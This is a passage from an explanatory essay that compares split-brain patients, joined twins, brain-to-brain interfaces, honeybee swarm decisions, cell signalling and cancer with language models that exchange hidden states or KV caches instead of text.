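| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
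| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The patients with complete cuts did much better when a task stayed within one hemisphere. TJ located all 26 touches when she could answer with the hand that had been touched. But when she had to name an object held in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. Her right hand couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square, which she blamed on her eyesight, but her left hand then did it quickly.

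Bekir and colleagues think these results support the classic account and the view that cross-cueing explains Pinto's findings. But some of the tests had very few trials, and NR followed spoken instructions and arranged the blocks well with either hand.

Brain scans support the contrast between BT and the others. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025) found that activity in the two hemispheres stayed coordinated across the brain when some of the fibres remained, and that a complete cut widely disrupted this coordination. All four of Bekir's patients still had the deeper connections, so those alone don't explain BT's performance. Simulated cuts in healthy people's brain networks led to the same conclusion, according to an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025).

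Coordinated activity doesn't prove that two regions are communicating, though. Two strangers in different cinemas may laugh at the same moment because they are watching the same film. Even after a complete cut, some networks for sensation and movement still seemed coordinated while patients failed the behavioural tests. The researchers therefore began to study whether watching the same film could make separated hemispheres look connected, as outlined in another abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

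BT's case suggests that a brain can keep working as one with only a small part of the corpus callosum, the main cable between its hemispheres, but even a small part could carry far more information than speech. The corpus callosum is about ten centimetres long and has about 250 million fibres, so one centimetre would contain 25 million if they were evenly spaced. At one bit per fibre per second, those would carry information at more than 600,000 times the rate of speech. Sperry reported that a one-centimetre strand was enough for animals' hemispheres to combine what they perceived, and put the minimum at several hundred thousand fibres. At the same rate per fibre, even 400,000 would carry about 10,000 times as much as speech. So neither case shows that something as slow as conversation could replace the corpus callosum.

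How the brain uses the fibres also matters, so the same number could be enough for one brain and too few for another. Researchers tested BT about six years after his operation, while some patients with a similar remnant still showed partial disconnections when tested within six months. Fernandez reports signs that BT's brain had developed unusual routes between its regions, possibly through the surviving strip. Nobody tested him soon after surgery, so it isn't certain that he ever had a deficit. People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection either, probably because their hemispheres develop other ways of working together.

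### Twins with connected brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects one twin's thalamus, a structure that relays most sensory signals to the cortex, to the other's. Most other public information about their connection comes from their family and journalists rather than from published experiments.

According to those accounts, one girl can sometimes tell what the other is seeing while her own eyes are covered, and each can taste some of what the other eats. Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, has reportedly objected when Krista ate it. Journalists have also described a hospital test in which electrodes recorded a response in the visual part of one girl's brain when light was flashed into the other's eyes. The family describes them as two people with different tastes who sometimes quarrel.

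If these accounts are accurate, the twins share some sensations without having become one agent. The ketchup story makes sense only if they have different preferences about the same taste. But as with L.B., the twins may be picking up cues that onlookers miss, since they can hear each other and feel each other move. An experiment would have to block those cues to measure how much passes through the bridge.

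### Brains joined by machines

In a brain-to-brain interface, a computer decodes activity recorded from one brain and stimulates another brain based on the result. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a review of the field, credits the first demonstration to Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues, who used rats. One rat pressed whichever of two levers a light indicated. Electrodes recorded its brain activity, and a computer converted the recording into pulses delivered to the brain of a second rat, which had the same levers but no light. The second rat chose correctly more often than chance but still made many mistakes. Pais-Vieira's group later linked several rats into a small network.

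The three monkeys that moved a marker together were not connected in this way. A computer combined recordings from their brains, but it sent nothing back into any of them.

Later animal experiments have sent more specific signals. *Optogenetic Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes an experiment in which a computer recorded brain activity related to one mouse's running speed and used pulses of light to stimulate neurons in another mouse, which then moved in a similar way. In 2025, *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* described a person steering two mice at once. The system decoded the person's brain signals into one of eight commands, such as "first mouse left, second mouse right". Each command could therefore carry up to three bits, compared with a single yes or no in most earlier systems, but the mice had no part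 in deciding where to go.

An early experiment with humans raised a similar question about who was acting. Two people played a game in which they defended a city by shooting down rockets. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* explains that only one player could see the game, and only the other, about a mile away, had a control pad. When the first player intended to fire, a magnetic pulse stimulated the part of the second player's brain that controls movement. The pair could defend the city together, but only the first player had a reason to fire at any given moment.

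In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) had five groups of three people play a simplified version of Tetris. One person in each group, the receiver, had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but couldn't see the gap it was meant to fill. The other two, the senders, could see the gap. Each sender looked at one of two lights, which flickered 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 times a second for "do not rotate". Electrodes on the scalp detected which light the sender was attending to. The system then sent the receiver a magnetic pulse for each sender, which made the receiver see a flash of light only if that sender had chosen "rotate".

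The receiver chose by looking at similar lights. The senders then saw the result and could send a second message to correct a mistake. On average, the groups got 13 of 16 blocks right (81.25 percent), compared with the half expected from guessing.

The system also made one sender unreliable by changing that sender's message to the wrong answer in 10 of the 16 trials. The receivers weren't told which sender it was, but over the session their choices came to match the good sender's more closely and did not come to match the bad sender's more closely. Bahrami's pairs had trouble conveying this information about reliability to each other. The receivers learned it by seeing after every trial whether the block had fitted, rather than through the link.

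Very little information got through. Perfect communication would have conveyed one bit per message. The measured figure was 0.336 bits for the good sender and 0.051 for the bad one. With two messages per trial, each sender sent 32 in a full session, so the totals were:

32 × 0.336 ≈ 10.8 bits from the good sender

32 × 0.051 ≈ 1.6 bits from the bad sender

Together that is about 12 bits for the whole session, roughly what a skilled typist produces in a second. Even this may be too high, because having so few trials could bias each figure by about 0.045 bits, according to Jiang and colleagues. They call this bias negligible. It is small compared with the good sender's figure, but almost as large as the bad sender's figure.

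The receivers in BrainNet had to notice a flash, remember that it meant "rotate" and decide whether to believe it. A lamp on the table could have carried the same message. So although BrainNet shows that a brain-to-brain link can support a team's decision, it doesn't test what would happen if people shared perceptions or half-formed thoughts.

Human experiments do not seem to have moved far beyond this. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, still presents BrainNet as the step that let several people make decisions together through linked brains. Lyreskog and colleagues classify such links by how directly they act on the brain and in how many directions information flows. Most existing links are direct but largely one-way. They raise the possibility that today's technology gives us connected minds but not yet collective ones.

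### How many subjects are there?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits a split-brain patient. If the patient has one mind, it is hard to explain how they can see a word, respond to it intelligently and sincerely deny having seen it. If the patient has two, it is hard to explain why they seem like one ordinary person in everyday life. And if the second mind appears only in the laboratory, we need to explain why flashing pictures at a person would create it. Nagel suspected that our idea of a single, countable mind might not apply to these patients.

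As de Haan and colleagues explain, the philosophers Michael Lockwood and Elizabeth Schechter have explored the possibility that a split brain contains more than one subject, and that these subjects share some experiences. Emotion would be an obvious candidate for a shared experience, since it spreads so easily between the hemispheres. But Sperry noted that we can't tell whether both hemispheres then share one feeling or whether a signal from one causes a second, matching feeling in the other. The same question arises when Krista eats ketchup and Tatiana tastes it.

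Roland Puccetti went further and argued that everyone has two minds, even before surgery. Surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere, and a conscious person remains whichever one they take out. Puccetti inferred that both minds must have been there from the start. Sperry disagreed. He held that the fibres between the hemispheres help produce a single consciousness in an intact brain. Puccetti's inference also has a gap. Each half of a broken bar magnet is a complete magnet, but that doesn't mean the bar was two magnets before it broke.

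Scientific theories of consciousness disagree as well. Integrated information theory picks out the parts of a system in which information is most integrated. In a simplified model in Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), cutting the links between two hemispheres replaces one main conscious system with two. The halves and the deeper structures they share still form a larger system, but a much less integrated one. If only the most integrated systems count as subjects, gradually thinning the connection could turn one subject into two at a definite point. In a symposium abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Christof Koch presents patients with partial and complete cuts between the hemispheres as evidence for a prediction of the theory.

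Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. It also seems to imply that a split brain has two subjects, since each hemisphere has its own frontal hub for broadcasting. Recurrent processing theory allows one mind to experience pieces of information that it cannot combine or report, so it is compatible with a single subject. If researchers could show that a split brain has only one subject, that would be strong evidence against the first two theories. Until then, using any of the three to count subjects assumes much of what is in dispute.

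Most of the experimental findings concern action, such as which hemisphere can name a picture, guide a hand, or use what the other has seen. BT's and BrainNet's results are of this kind. Even P.S.'s career plans are evidence of the goals his hemispheres could express, and only indirectly of what it was like to be him. Pinto's confidence ratings come closer to experience, because patients are reporting how things seem to them. But DDC felt most confident when he was guessing, so a feeling of having seen the whole scene doesn't show that the brain has put it together.

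De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would ask a patient to choose one of four options silently, by imagining a particular activity, and use brain scans to read each hemisphere's choice. Unrelated choices would be strong evidence for two separate deciders. Matching choices would be harder to interpret, because two separate halves might have the same preferences, as P.S.'s did for most of the words on his second list.

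## Can a group act as one with very little communication?

Even the centimetre of fibres left in BT's brain could carry far more than speech, so honeybees are a better test of whether a group can act as one through a slow channel. In spring, a crowded colony divides, and the old queen leaves with about half the workers. Several thousand bees then hang in a cluster, usually from a branch, until they choose a new home and move into it together. Their choice affects whether they survive the winter. In one comparison, 74 percent of colonies with 40 litres of space survived, compared with 28 percent of those with 15 litres.

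Yet most of the bees never visit a possible site, and most of the others visit only one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out.

### How a swarm chooses a home

Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts. A scout that finds a promising hole flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it themselves.

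Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well this works on Appledore Island in Maine, which has hardly any trees and therefore few natural holes to compete with the researchers' boxes. They gave each of five swarms a choice of one 40-litre box and four acceptable but cramped 15-litre boxes. Four swarms chose the large one. If swarms chose at random, at least four of the five would pick the large box in only about one in 150 such experiments. In all four cases, scouts had found at least one small box before the large one, twice about four hours earlier.

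No scout needs to compare the boxes. A scout from a better site dances for longer. Seeley and Buhrman counted an average of 35 to 38 waggle runs per dance for a large box and 13 to 14 for a small one. The large box therefore gains recruits faster, and some of those recruits dance for it too. Each scout also dances less every time she returns from the same site and soon stops going there, so a site with weak support loses its visitors. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* notes that foraging bees also choose well without any one bee comparing food sources.

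This can fail, as it did in the fifth swarm. The two scouts that found the large box didn't dance for it, and the swarm chose a small one.

The scouts also seem to use a quorum at the nest site to tell when the decision is over. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, watched the cluster and two nest boxes at the same time. Once 10 to 15 or more bees were at one box, scouts began to make a piping sound in the cluster, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Researchers had long supposed that scouts waited until every dancer was advertising the same site, but the study found that this agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient. In one swarm, piping started while the dances were almost evenly divided between the boxes. Like the voting rules that can make a population act like one agent, a quorum lets the swarm decide without requiring everyone to agree.

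### How many bits are in a dance?

The information in a dance is how much it reduces a follower's uncertainty. Schürch and Ratnieks (2015), in *The spatial information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, calculated this from measurements of bees that had been foraging. They assumed that, before the dance, the site could be at any distance up to 14 kilometres, the farthest anyone has recorded a bee foraging. The distance indicated by a typical dance had an error with a standard deviation of 147 metres. A bell-shaped error of that size leaves as much uncertainty as a band about 608 metres wide in which every point is equally likely. The dance therefore picks out one of about 23 such bands (14,000 ÷ 608), which takes about 4.5 bits.

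Direction adds 2.9 bits, enough to pick one of seven or eight equal slices of the compass, which brings the total to about 7.4 bits. A follower who already knew that bees in her area never fly beyond 7 kilometres would gain one bit less.

That figure covers only the site's location. A dance conveys even less information about the site's quality, because dances vary so much. In one of Seeley and Buhrman's swarms, dances for the large box averaged 37.5 runs with a standard deviation of 27.7, and those for the small box averaged 14.2 with a standard deviation of 11.1. If both kinds of dance were equally common and the lengths of each kind roughly followed a bell curve, an observer who guessed "large box" whenever a dance had more than about 22 runs would be right roughly three times in four. A yes-or-no answer with that accuracy carries about 0.2 bits.

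Dances for the large box lasted about 85 seconds, so they conveyed less than a tenth of a bit per second. Human speech is about 400 times as fast.

The swarm makes up for the noise by using many bees. In a later test with large and small boxes, when one scout from each was compared, the scout from the large box danced more about 81 percent of the time. When the dancing of six scouts from each was combined, the group from the large box danced more every time.

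### How the bees avoid a tie

Recruitment by dancing could leave a swarm evenly split between two good sites, and a swarm that tries to fly in two directions may lose its queen. Scouts help to prevent such splits by butting dancers with their heads while giving a short buzz. A dancer that receives several of these signals usually stops dancing.

Seeley et al. (2011) offered two swarms a pair of identical boxes and painted the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. Once the swarms had chosen, the pattern disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own. By then the signals seemed to be stopping all dancing, which would help get the scouts back to the cluster before it left.

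The process closely resembles a standard model of how brains make simple choices. When a monkey decides whether to look left or right, a separate population of neurons builds up activity for each option. The activity leaks away unless new evidence keeps arriving, each population inhibits the other, and the monkey moves its eyes when one population reaches a threshold. In a swarm, the number of scouts committed to a site corresponds to neural activity, scouts' loss of interest to the leak, stop signals to the inhibition, and the quorum to the threshold.

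Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, worked out when the stop signals break a tie. Take two sites of equal value v. Let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to each, u the share committed to neither, and s the strength of stop signalling. The share a then changes at the rate

v·u + v·u·a − a/v − s·a·b.

The four terms stand for scouts that find the site by themselves, scouts recruited by dances, scouts that lose interest, and scouts stopped by supporters of the other site. The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped. Subtracting it shows that the lead of one site over the other, a − b, changes at the rate

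(v·u − 1/v) × (a − b).

The stop signals cancel out here, because both sites lose the same number of dancers to them. They still matter, because a scout that stops dancing becomes uncommitted and is free to follow another dance. If more than 1/v² of the scouts are uncommitted, the larger camp recruits enough of them for a small lead to grow. If fewer are, the lead shrinks and the swarm returns to a tie. Without stop signals the uncommitted share settles below that level, so the tie lasts. For v above 1, stop signalling breaks it only when

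s > 4v³/(v² − 1)².

On the model's scale, that means s must exceed about 3.6 when v is 2, but only about 1.7 when v is 3. The same swarm could therefore pick at random between two good sites and stay undecided between two poor ones. In simulations by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stuck between two poor sites switched to a better third site when scouts discovered it.

The claim that stop signals prevent deadlock comes from models, since Seeley et al. did not remove the signals from a real swarm. But the swarm's resemblance to neurons has encouraged researchers to study swarms as though they were single animals. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* treats differences in nest quality as stimuli and the colony's choice as one organism's response, like a person's judgment of which of two weights feels heavier.

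Bees in a swarm have no fixed connections to one another. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) describes Ricard Solé and colleagues' distinction between "solid" brains, which have lasting connections, and "liquid" brains, such as ant colonies, whose members move around and meet briefly. By the test of predicting behaviour, a swarm qualifies as a collective agent while it looks for a home, because someone who assumed it was trying to get the best available hole would have predicted four of Seeley and Buhrman's five results.

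### Why the bees don't work against one another

Scouts for rival sites interrupt each other but have no reason to mislead each other, because they will all live with the same queen in whichever hole the swarm chooses. Workers pass on their genes mainly by helping her reproduce. Seeley and Buhrman make the general point that groups can become highly organised when natural selection acts more through competition between groups than through competition within them.

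Bees in a colony do have one serious conflict, over who gets to produce males. A male bee grows from an unfertilised egg, so workers can have sons even though they don't mate. Relatedness, the share of genes that two relatives have in common by descent, shows what each worker stands to gain:

| Mother of the male | A worker's relatedness to him |
|---|---|
| The worker herself | 1/2 |
| A full sister | 3/8 |
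| The queen | 1/4 |
| A half-sister | 1/8 |

A queen mates with many males, often ten or more, so most workers in a colony are half-sisters. If k fathers have equal numbers of daughters, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

(1/k) × 3/8 + (1 − 1/k) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4k).

With ten fathers this comes to 0.15, well below the 0.25 for the queen's sons. Every worker would pass on more of her genes through her own sons, but she does better if other workers leave male eggs to the queen. Evolution should therefore favour workers that stop each other from reproducing, and Ratnieks predicted in the 1980s that honeybees would do this.

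He and Visscher tested this by placing male eggs from queens and from workers in ordinary colonies. Within a day, workers had removed nearly all the workers' eggs but left about half of the queens'. This behaviour, called worker policing, is so effective that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. It takes very little communication, because a bee only has to tell the two kinds of egg apart, probably by smell.

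High relatedness alone would not explain why workers refrain from laying eggs, since honeybee workers are less closely related to each other than workers in colonies whose queen mates once. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing was more effective. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and fails to raise another, policing breaks down and many workers start to lay. The workers can still communicate by dance, touch and smell, but they no longer share a way to reproduce.

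### When a cell stops serving the body

The cells of an animal have even more in common than bees do, because they descend from one fertilised egg and are almost genetically identical. Only eggs and sperm start the next generation, so a liver cell can usually pass on its genes only by keeping the animal alive.

Cancer occurs when that arrangement fails. A mutation lets a cell divide when it shouldn't, its descendants inherit the mutation, and the fastest-dividing lines take over. Natural selection within the body then favours cells that damage it. These cells' success is almost always temporary because the tumour dies with its host, although one contagious cancer in dogs has spread from animal to animal for thousands of years. Bodies have defences that play the same role as worker policing. Damaged cells can destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many of those that don't.

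The biologist Michael Levin gives communication a larger role. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) builds on bioelectric explanations that describe cancer as a cell's isolation from the information that holds a collective together. On this view, a cell that loses contact with its neighbours goes back to pursuing goals at the scale of a single cell. Many tumour cells do have fewer working connections with the healthy tissue around them.

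But the cells in some brain tumours are well connected. Glioblastoma cells grow long, thin tubes and join them through gap junctions, small channels that let ions and molecules pass directly from cell to cell. These networks help the tumour survive radiotherapy. Better communication helps the cancer cells work together more effectively, which harms the patient.

### Can shared signals create a larger goal?

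Levin starts with gap junctions, which also connect healthy cells. A cell can usually tell that a chemical message came from outside because the message arrives at receptors on its surface. A signal that enters through a gap junction carries no mark of its origin, so the cell responds to it much as it would to its own signal. Levin argues that cells linked this way can share memories, take account of conditions far beyond their own surroundings, and pursue goals that no single cell could have, such as building a limb of the right size. Bennett describes the result as a network with a wider field of perception than any of its cells.

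Flatworms called planarians provide some of the best evidence. If you cut the head and tail off one, the middle normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues soaked such pieces for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. The others looked normal, but when the researchers later cut them again, in plain water, about a quarter of them also grew two heads. The researchers had not altered the worms' genes, yet briefly disrupting the signals between cells had changed the body the pieces built weeks later.

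This fits a prediction by Levin and Richard Watson, which Harré and colleagues quote, that scientists should be able to control growth and form by rewriting the signals between cells, without genetic changes. But the flatworm results came before the prediction, so they aren't an independent test of it.

Critics object to the word "goal". A chemical switch with two stable states could keep its setting after the octanol has gone, just as a light switch stays on after you take your hand away, and we don't describe a light switch as remembering a goal. Other researchers have produced two-headed planarians by silencing the gene for beta-catenin, a protein that helps to determine which end becomes the tail. Octanol also affects cells in other ways, so blocked gap junctions may not be the whole cause. Levin replies that talk of goals is useful because it helps researchers see where to intervene.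 For example, you can change the temperature of a house by resetting the thermostat, without rewiring the heating. As with List's thermostat, though, talk of goals adds little if researchers can predict the same things just as easily from the chemistry.

Whether or not we use that word, the worms show that signals between cells can determine what a group of cells builds. But the cells in one planarian belong to the same animal and have almost the same genes, so the worms don't show that signals could unite cells whose interests conflict.

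A swarm can manage with so few bits because its members already have so much in common. Schürch and Ratnieks note that a small amount of information can be very valuable when the receivers already know how to respond to it. Scouts inherit a preference for roomy holes with small entrances, as well as their responses to dances, stop signals and a quorum. They benefit from the same choice, and policing limits the main conflict among them. A dance only has to add what evolution could not supply in advance, such as the location of a good hole 1,700 metres to the south.

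## How can language models exchange internal states instead of text?

Scout bees can decide with short messages because they all inherit the same responses. Two copies of a language model have even more in common. Their weights are identical, so a given list of numbers has the same effect in both. Such copies usually communicate by writing text, as people do, but a program that runs both can also feed the numbers behind one copy's text straight into the other. Passing a model's internal numbers to another model instead of written text is called latent communication. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the field, compares eighteen works that do this.

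### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it has to continue the text "The capital of Australia is". It works roughly like this:

1. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding. At this stage, "is" has the same numbers in every text.
2. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's list in light of the tokens before it. The list that comes out of a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. After enough layers, the hidden state for "is" also reflects that the sentence is about Australia and needs a capital.
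3. From the last token's final hidden state, the model computes a probability for every token it knows. It might give "Canberra" 55 percent and "Sydney" 40 percent.
4. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Tokens influence one another through attention. At each layer, the model computes three more lists from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the model adds to the current token's hidden state. The query is roughly like a library search, the keys like catalogue cards and the values like the contents of the books.

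The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. When it predicts the next token, the model can access the earlier text only through this cache. If a program swapped in a different cache, the model would continue as if it had processed different text, and several methods of latent communication rely on this.

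Speed is another reason to avoid text, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found that a small model took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while translating its cache for another model took 0.09 seconds.

### What a written word leaves out

Suppose the model outputs "Canberra" because that word has the highest probability, 55 percent. A second model receives the same word it would have received if the probability had been 99 percent. It receives neither the probability nor the runner-up.

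The first model could reduce this loss by writing "probably Canberra, possibly Sydney", and with enough words it could give all the probabilities. But it would have to select the details worth spelling out, and the second model would have to build its own hidden states from the words. Liu describes an early method, CIPHER, that keeps the probabilities automatically. It sends an average of the embeddings of all the words, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single word. Here the message would be 55 percent "Canberra" and 40 percent "Sydney", with the remaining 5 percent spread across all the other words.

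The configuration that Qwen publishes for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, shows how much larger an internal message can be:

- The model knows 151,936 tokens. Choosing one of them takes at most log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17.2 bits.
- A hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, which makes 65,536 bits.
- For each token, the KV cache holds a key and a value in each of 8 groups at each of 36 layers. Every key or value has 128 numbers, so the total is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 1,179,648 bits.

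| What the sender passes on | Raw size in bits | Compared with one token |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 17.2 | 1 |
| One hidden state | 65,536 | about 3,800 times |
| KV cache for one token | 1,179,648 | about 68,500 times |

These are raw capacities, and the amount of information actually sent can be much smaller. The model's weights and the text it has read determine the whole KV cache, so anyone with the same model and text could recompute it. If the sender has read 100 tokens, its cache takes up 118 million bits, but it can't give a copy of the sender more information than the text itself, which would take roughly 1,700 bits to send.

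The rest is work the sender has already done on the text. If the receiver is a copy that has read the same text, the cache may save time but gives it no new information. So sharing a cache always pools work, but it gives the receiver new information only if the sender has seen something the receiver hasn't.

### Handing a cache to an identical model

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system made of copies of one model. In one version, the copies act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Suppose a simpler system has just a planner and a solver, both copies of Qwen3-8B, and the question is "A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" The question and the planner's instructions total 100 tokens.

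1. The planner reads the text, which fills its cache with keys and values for 100 positions.
2. Normally it would now turn its last hidden state into probabilities and write a word. Instead, the program multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and feeds the result back in, as if it were the embedding of a 101st token. The result doesn't have to match any word. It might lie somewhere between "hour" and "minutes".
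3. The planner repeats this, say, 40 times. Zou and colleagues call these steps latent thoughts. Each adds its own keys and values, so the cache now covers 140 positions and takes up about 20.6 megabytes.
4. The program puts this cache in front of the solver's own instructions, which start at position 141.
5. As the solver works through its instructions, its queries find matching keys in the planner's part of the cache and bring in the planner's values.
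6. The solver writes "11:05".

The planner never wrote a sentence such as "add an hour, then 25 minutes", although it may have computed something equivalent. Forty written tokens would have taken at most 86 bytes. Because the planner made no random choices, the solver could have computed all 20.6 megabytes itself from the question and the planner's instructions.

Step 2 uses a matrix because the first layer takes embeddings as input, and hidden states from the last layer are quite different from embeddings. Every model already has one matrix that turns final hidden states into scores for words and another that holds the embeddings of those words. Zou and colleagues use one calculation, with no training, to get a third matrix that approximately undoes the first and then applies the second.

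They also prove that the solver's output is the same as if it had processed the planner's inputs itself. At each layer, the same weights and inputs produce the same keys and values, so attention produces the same result. In this sense the transfer loses nothing, but it also passes on any flaws in the plan.

Another of their theorems concerns how much a latent thought could express. It assumes that a hidden state combines 4,096 basic meanings, each of which is absent, present or present in a negative form. That allows 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ different states, and distinguishing that many in text would take

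4,096 × log 3 / log 151,936 ≈ 377 tokens.

The calculation counts every combination as a message the model might send. Counting ten-letter words the same way gives 141 trillion, but English uses only a tiny fraction of them.

### Why a cache can't go just anywhere

The planner's cache could stay unchanged because it came first. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the sender's cache after the receiver's instructions, which causes a problem with positions.

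Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that grows with each place in the text. They rotate queries in the same way, so a comparison between a query and a key depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. But a stored key keeps its old rotation. If the receiver's instructions take up 200 positions, the sender's seventh token belongs at position 207, while its key is still rotated for position 7. Jin and colleagues therefore rotate all the sender's keys by another 200 positions. The values have no rotation and can stay as they are. *KVCOMM* (2025), which describes another method for reusing caches, reports that the mismatch in rotation can be orders of magnitude larger than the differences in content.

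Rotation can't fix everything, because a token's keys and values also depend on the text before it. According to *KV Packet* (2026), a stored cache is strictly valid only at the same position and after the same text. Suppose the solver's instructions began "All times are in Tokyo". The planner would have computed its entry for "9:40" without that sentence, and rotating the entry wouldn't add that information. Jin and colleagues therefore treat receiving a cache as only approximately the same as reading the text, and they share caches only between copies of the same model.

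### Why different models are hard to link

Two different models may have different numbers of layers, store keys of different lengths and split text into different tokens. Even when their caches have the same shape, the models store different numbers in them. Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B, for example, have caches of exactly the same shape, so a program can put one model's cache straight into the other. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, tried this with two pairs of models and concluded that a raw cache from a different model is generally not usable. Khare instead mixes the two models' caches, for example half and half, so that the receiver keeps part of its own.

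The mismatch arises because the order of the numbers in a model's hidden states is arbitrary. An engineer could shuffle the positions of the 4,096 numbers, shuffle the weights to match, and get exactly the same text out. Nothing in training pushes two separate models towards the same order, so the same position can represent different things in each, just as "shelf 17, third book" can refer to different books in two libraries.

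Models from the same family may be similar enough for a simple conversion. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) describes a method that removes the rotation from the sender's keys, multiplies them by a matrix and applies the receiver's rotation. Researchers can calculate this matrix directly from examples, while other methods train a neural network as a translator.

In Cache-to-Cache, both models first read the same text. The program matches their tokens by spelling and pairs their layers in order, starting with the last layer of each. For each pair, the translator uses both caches to compute an addition to the receiver's cache. Because nothing is overwritten, the receiver keeps its own reading of the text. The translator also learns a switch for each layer that can block the addition. Fu and colleagues train only the translator, adjusting it until the receiver predicts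 the right words. Since both models have read the same text, the sender's cache can't supply any text that is new to the receiver, but it can supply the sender's interpretation and what the sender learned in training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, also cover the case where only the sender has seen the text, so the receiver must get its content from the sender. Their translator pairs layers by relative depth, so layer 14 of a 28-layer receiver takes its input from layer 18 of a 36-layer sender. It uses a separate small network for each group of keys and each group of values.

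In training, the translator first learns to produce the cache the receiver would have built if it had read the text. Then it learns to help the receiver give good answers, sometimes with the text available and sometimes without it. Two senders can also read separate documents before anyone asks a question. The program translates both caches, joins them end to end and renumbers the positions.

A sender that doesn't know what the receiver already has may pass on the wrong information, as with Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with XKV, a translator for two models that each hold part of the evidence. XKV condenses both models' caches into a few summaries and combines them in one small memory. It then queries that memory for each position in the receiver's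 cache to get a correction for that position. The corrections therefore depend on what both models hold. They are all zero before training, so XKV initially leaves the receiver as it was and learns only what to change.

In XKV, a third system reads the internal states of the sender and the receiver and edits one of those states. This is a message only in a loose sense, because it happens without the sender selecting any content or the receiver requesting it.

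### Sending hidden states

A sender can also put hidden states into the receiver's input, where words normally enter, instead of into its cache. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Interlat. While the sender writes a plan, the program saves the last-layer hidden state for each token. A small trained network, the adapter, adjusts these states to suit the receiver. Two markers show where the message starts and ends in the receiver's input, and the receiver computes its own keys and values from the adjusted states. In a model like Qwen3-8B, each hidden state in the message would be one-eighteenth the size of a token's KV cache.

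The receiver has to learn to interpret these messages. During training, Du and colleagues replace a varying share of the hidden states with the embeddings of the plan's words, so the receiver gets the new format mixed with one it can already process. They also train it to respond differently to the right message and to a message from another task. Otherwise it could learn to ignore messages and still do fairly well from the task description.

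A plan can run to more than 400 steps, so Du and colleagues train a second model to produce a short message directly. This model feeds its own hidden states back in as input, much as the planner does in LatentMAS. The shortest messages have eight steps, less than 2 percent of the full length, and take 0.2 seconds to generate instead of 9.2. Unlike a full-length message, an eight-step message has no written plan behind it that someone could look up.

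### Shared and private thoughts

Hidden states and caches may contain a lot that the receiver doesn't need. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, try to find the separate "thoughts" behind several models' states and pass on only some of them. In their example, two models consider how to get to the airport. One considers luggage and speed and recommends a car, while the other considers speed and punctuality and recommends a train. Speed is a shared thought, while luggage and punctuality are private.

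Let Z be the list of all the thoughts, each represented by a number, and let H be the hidden states of all the models together. An unknown function f turns thoughts into states:

H = f(Z).

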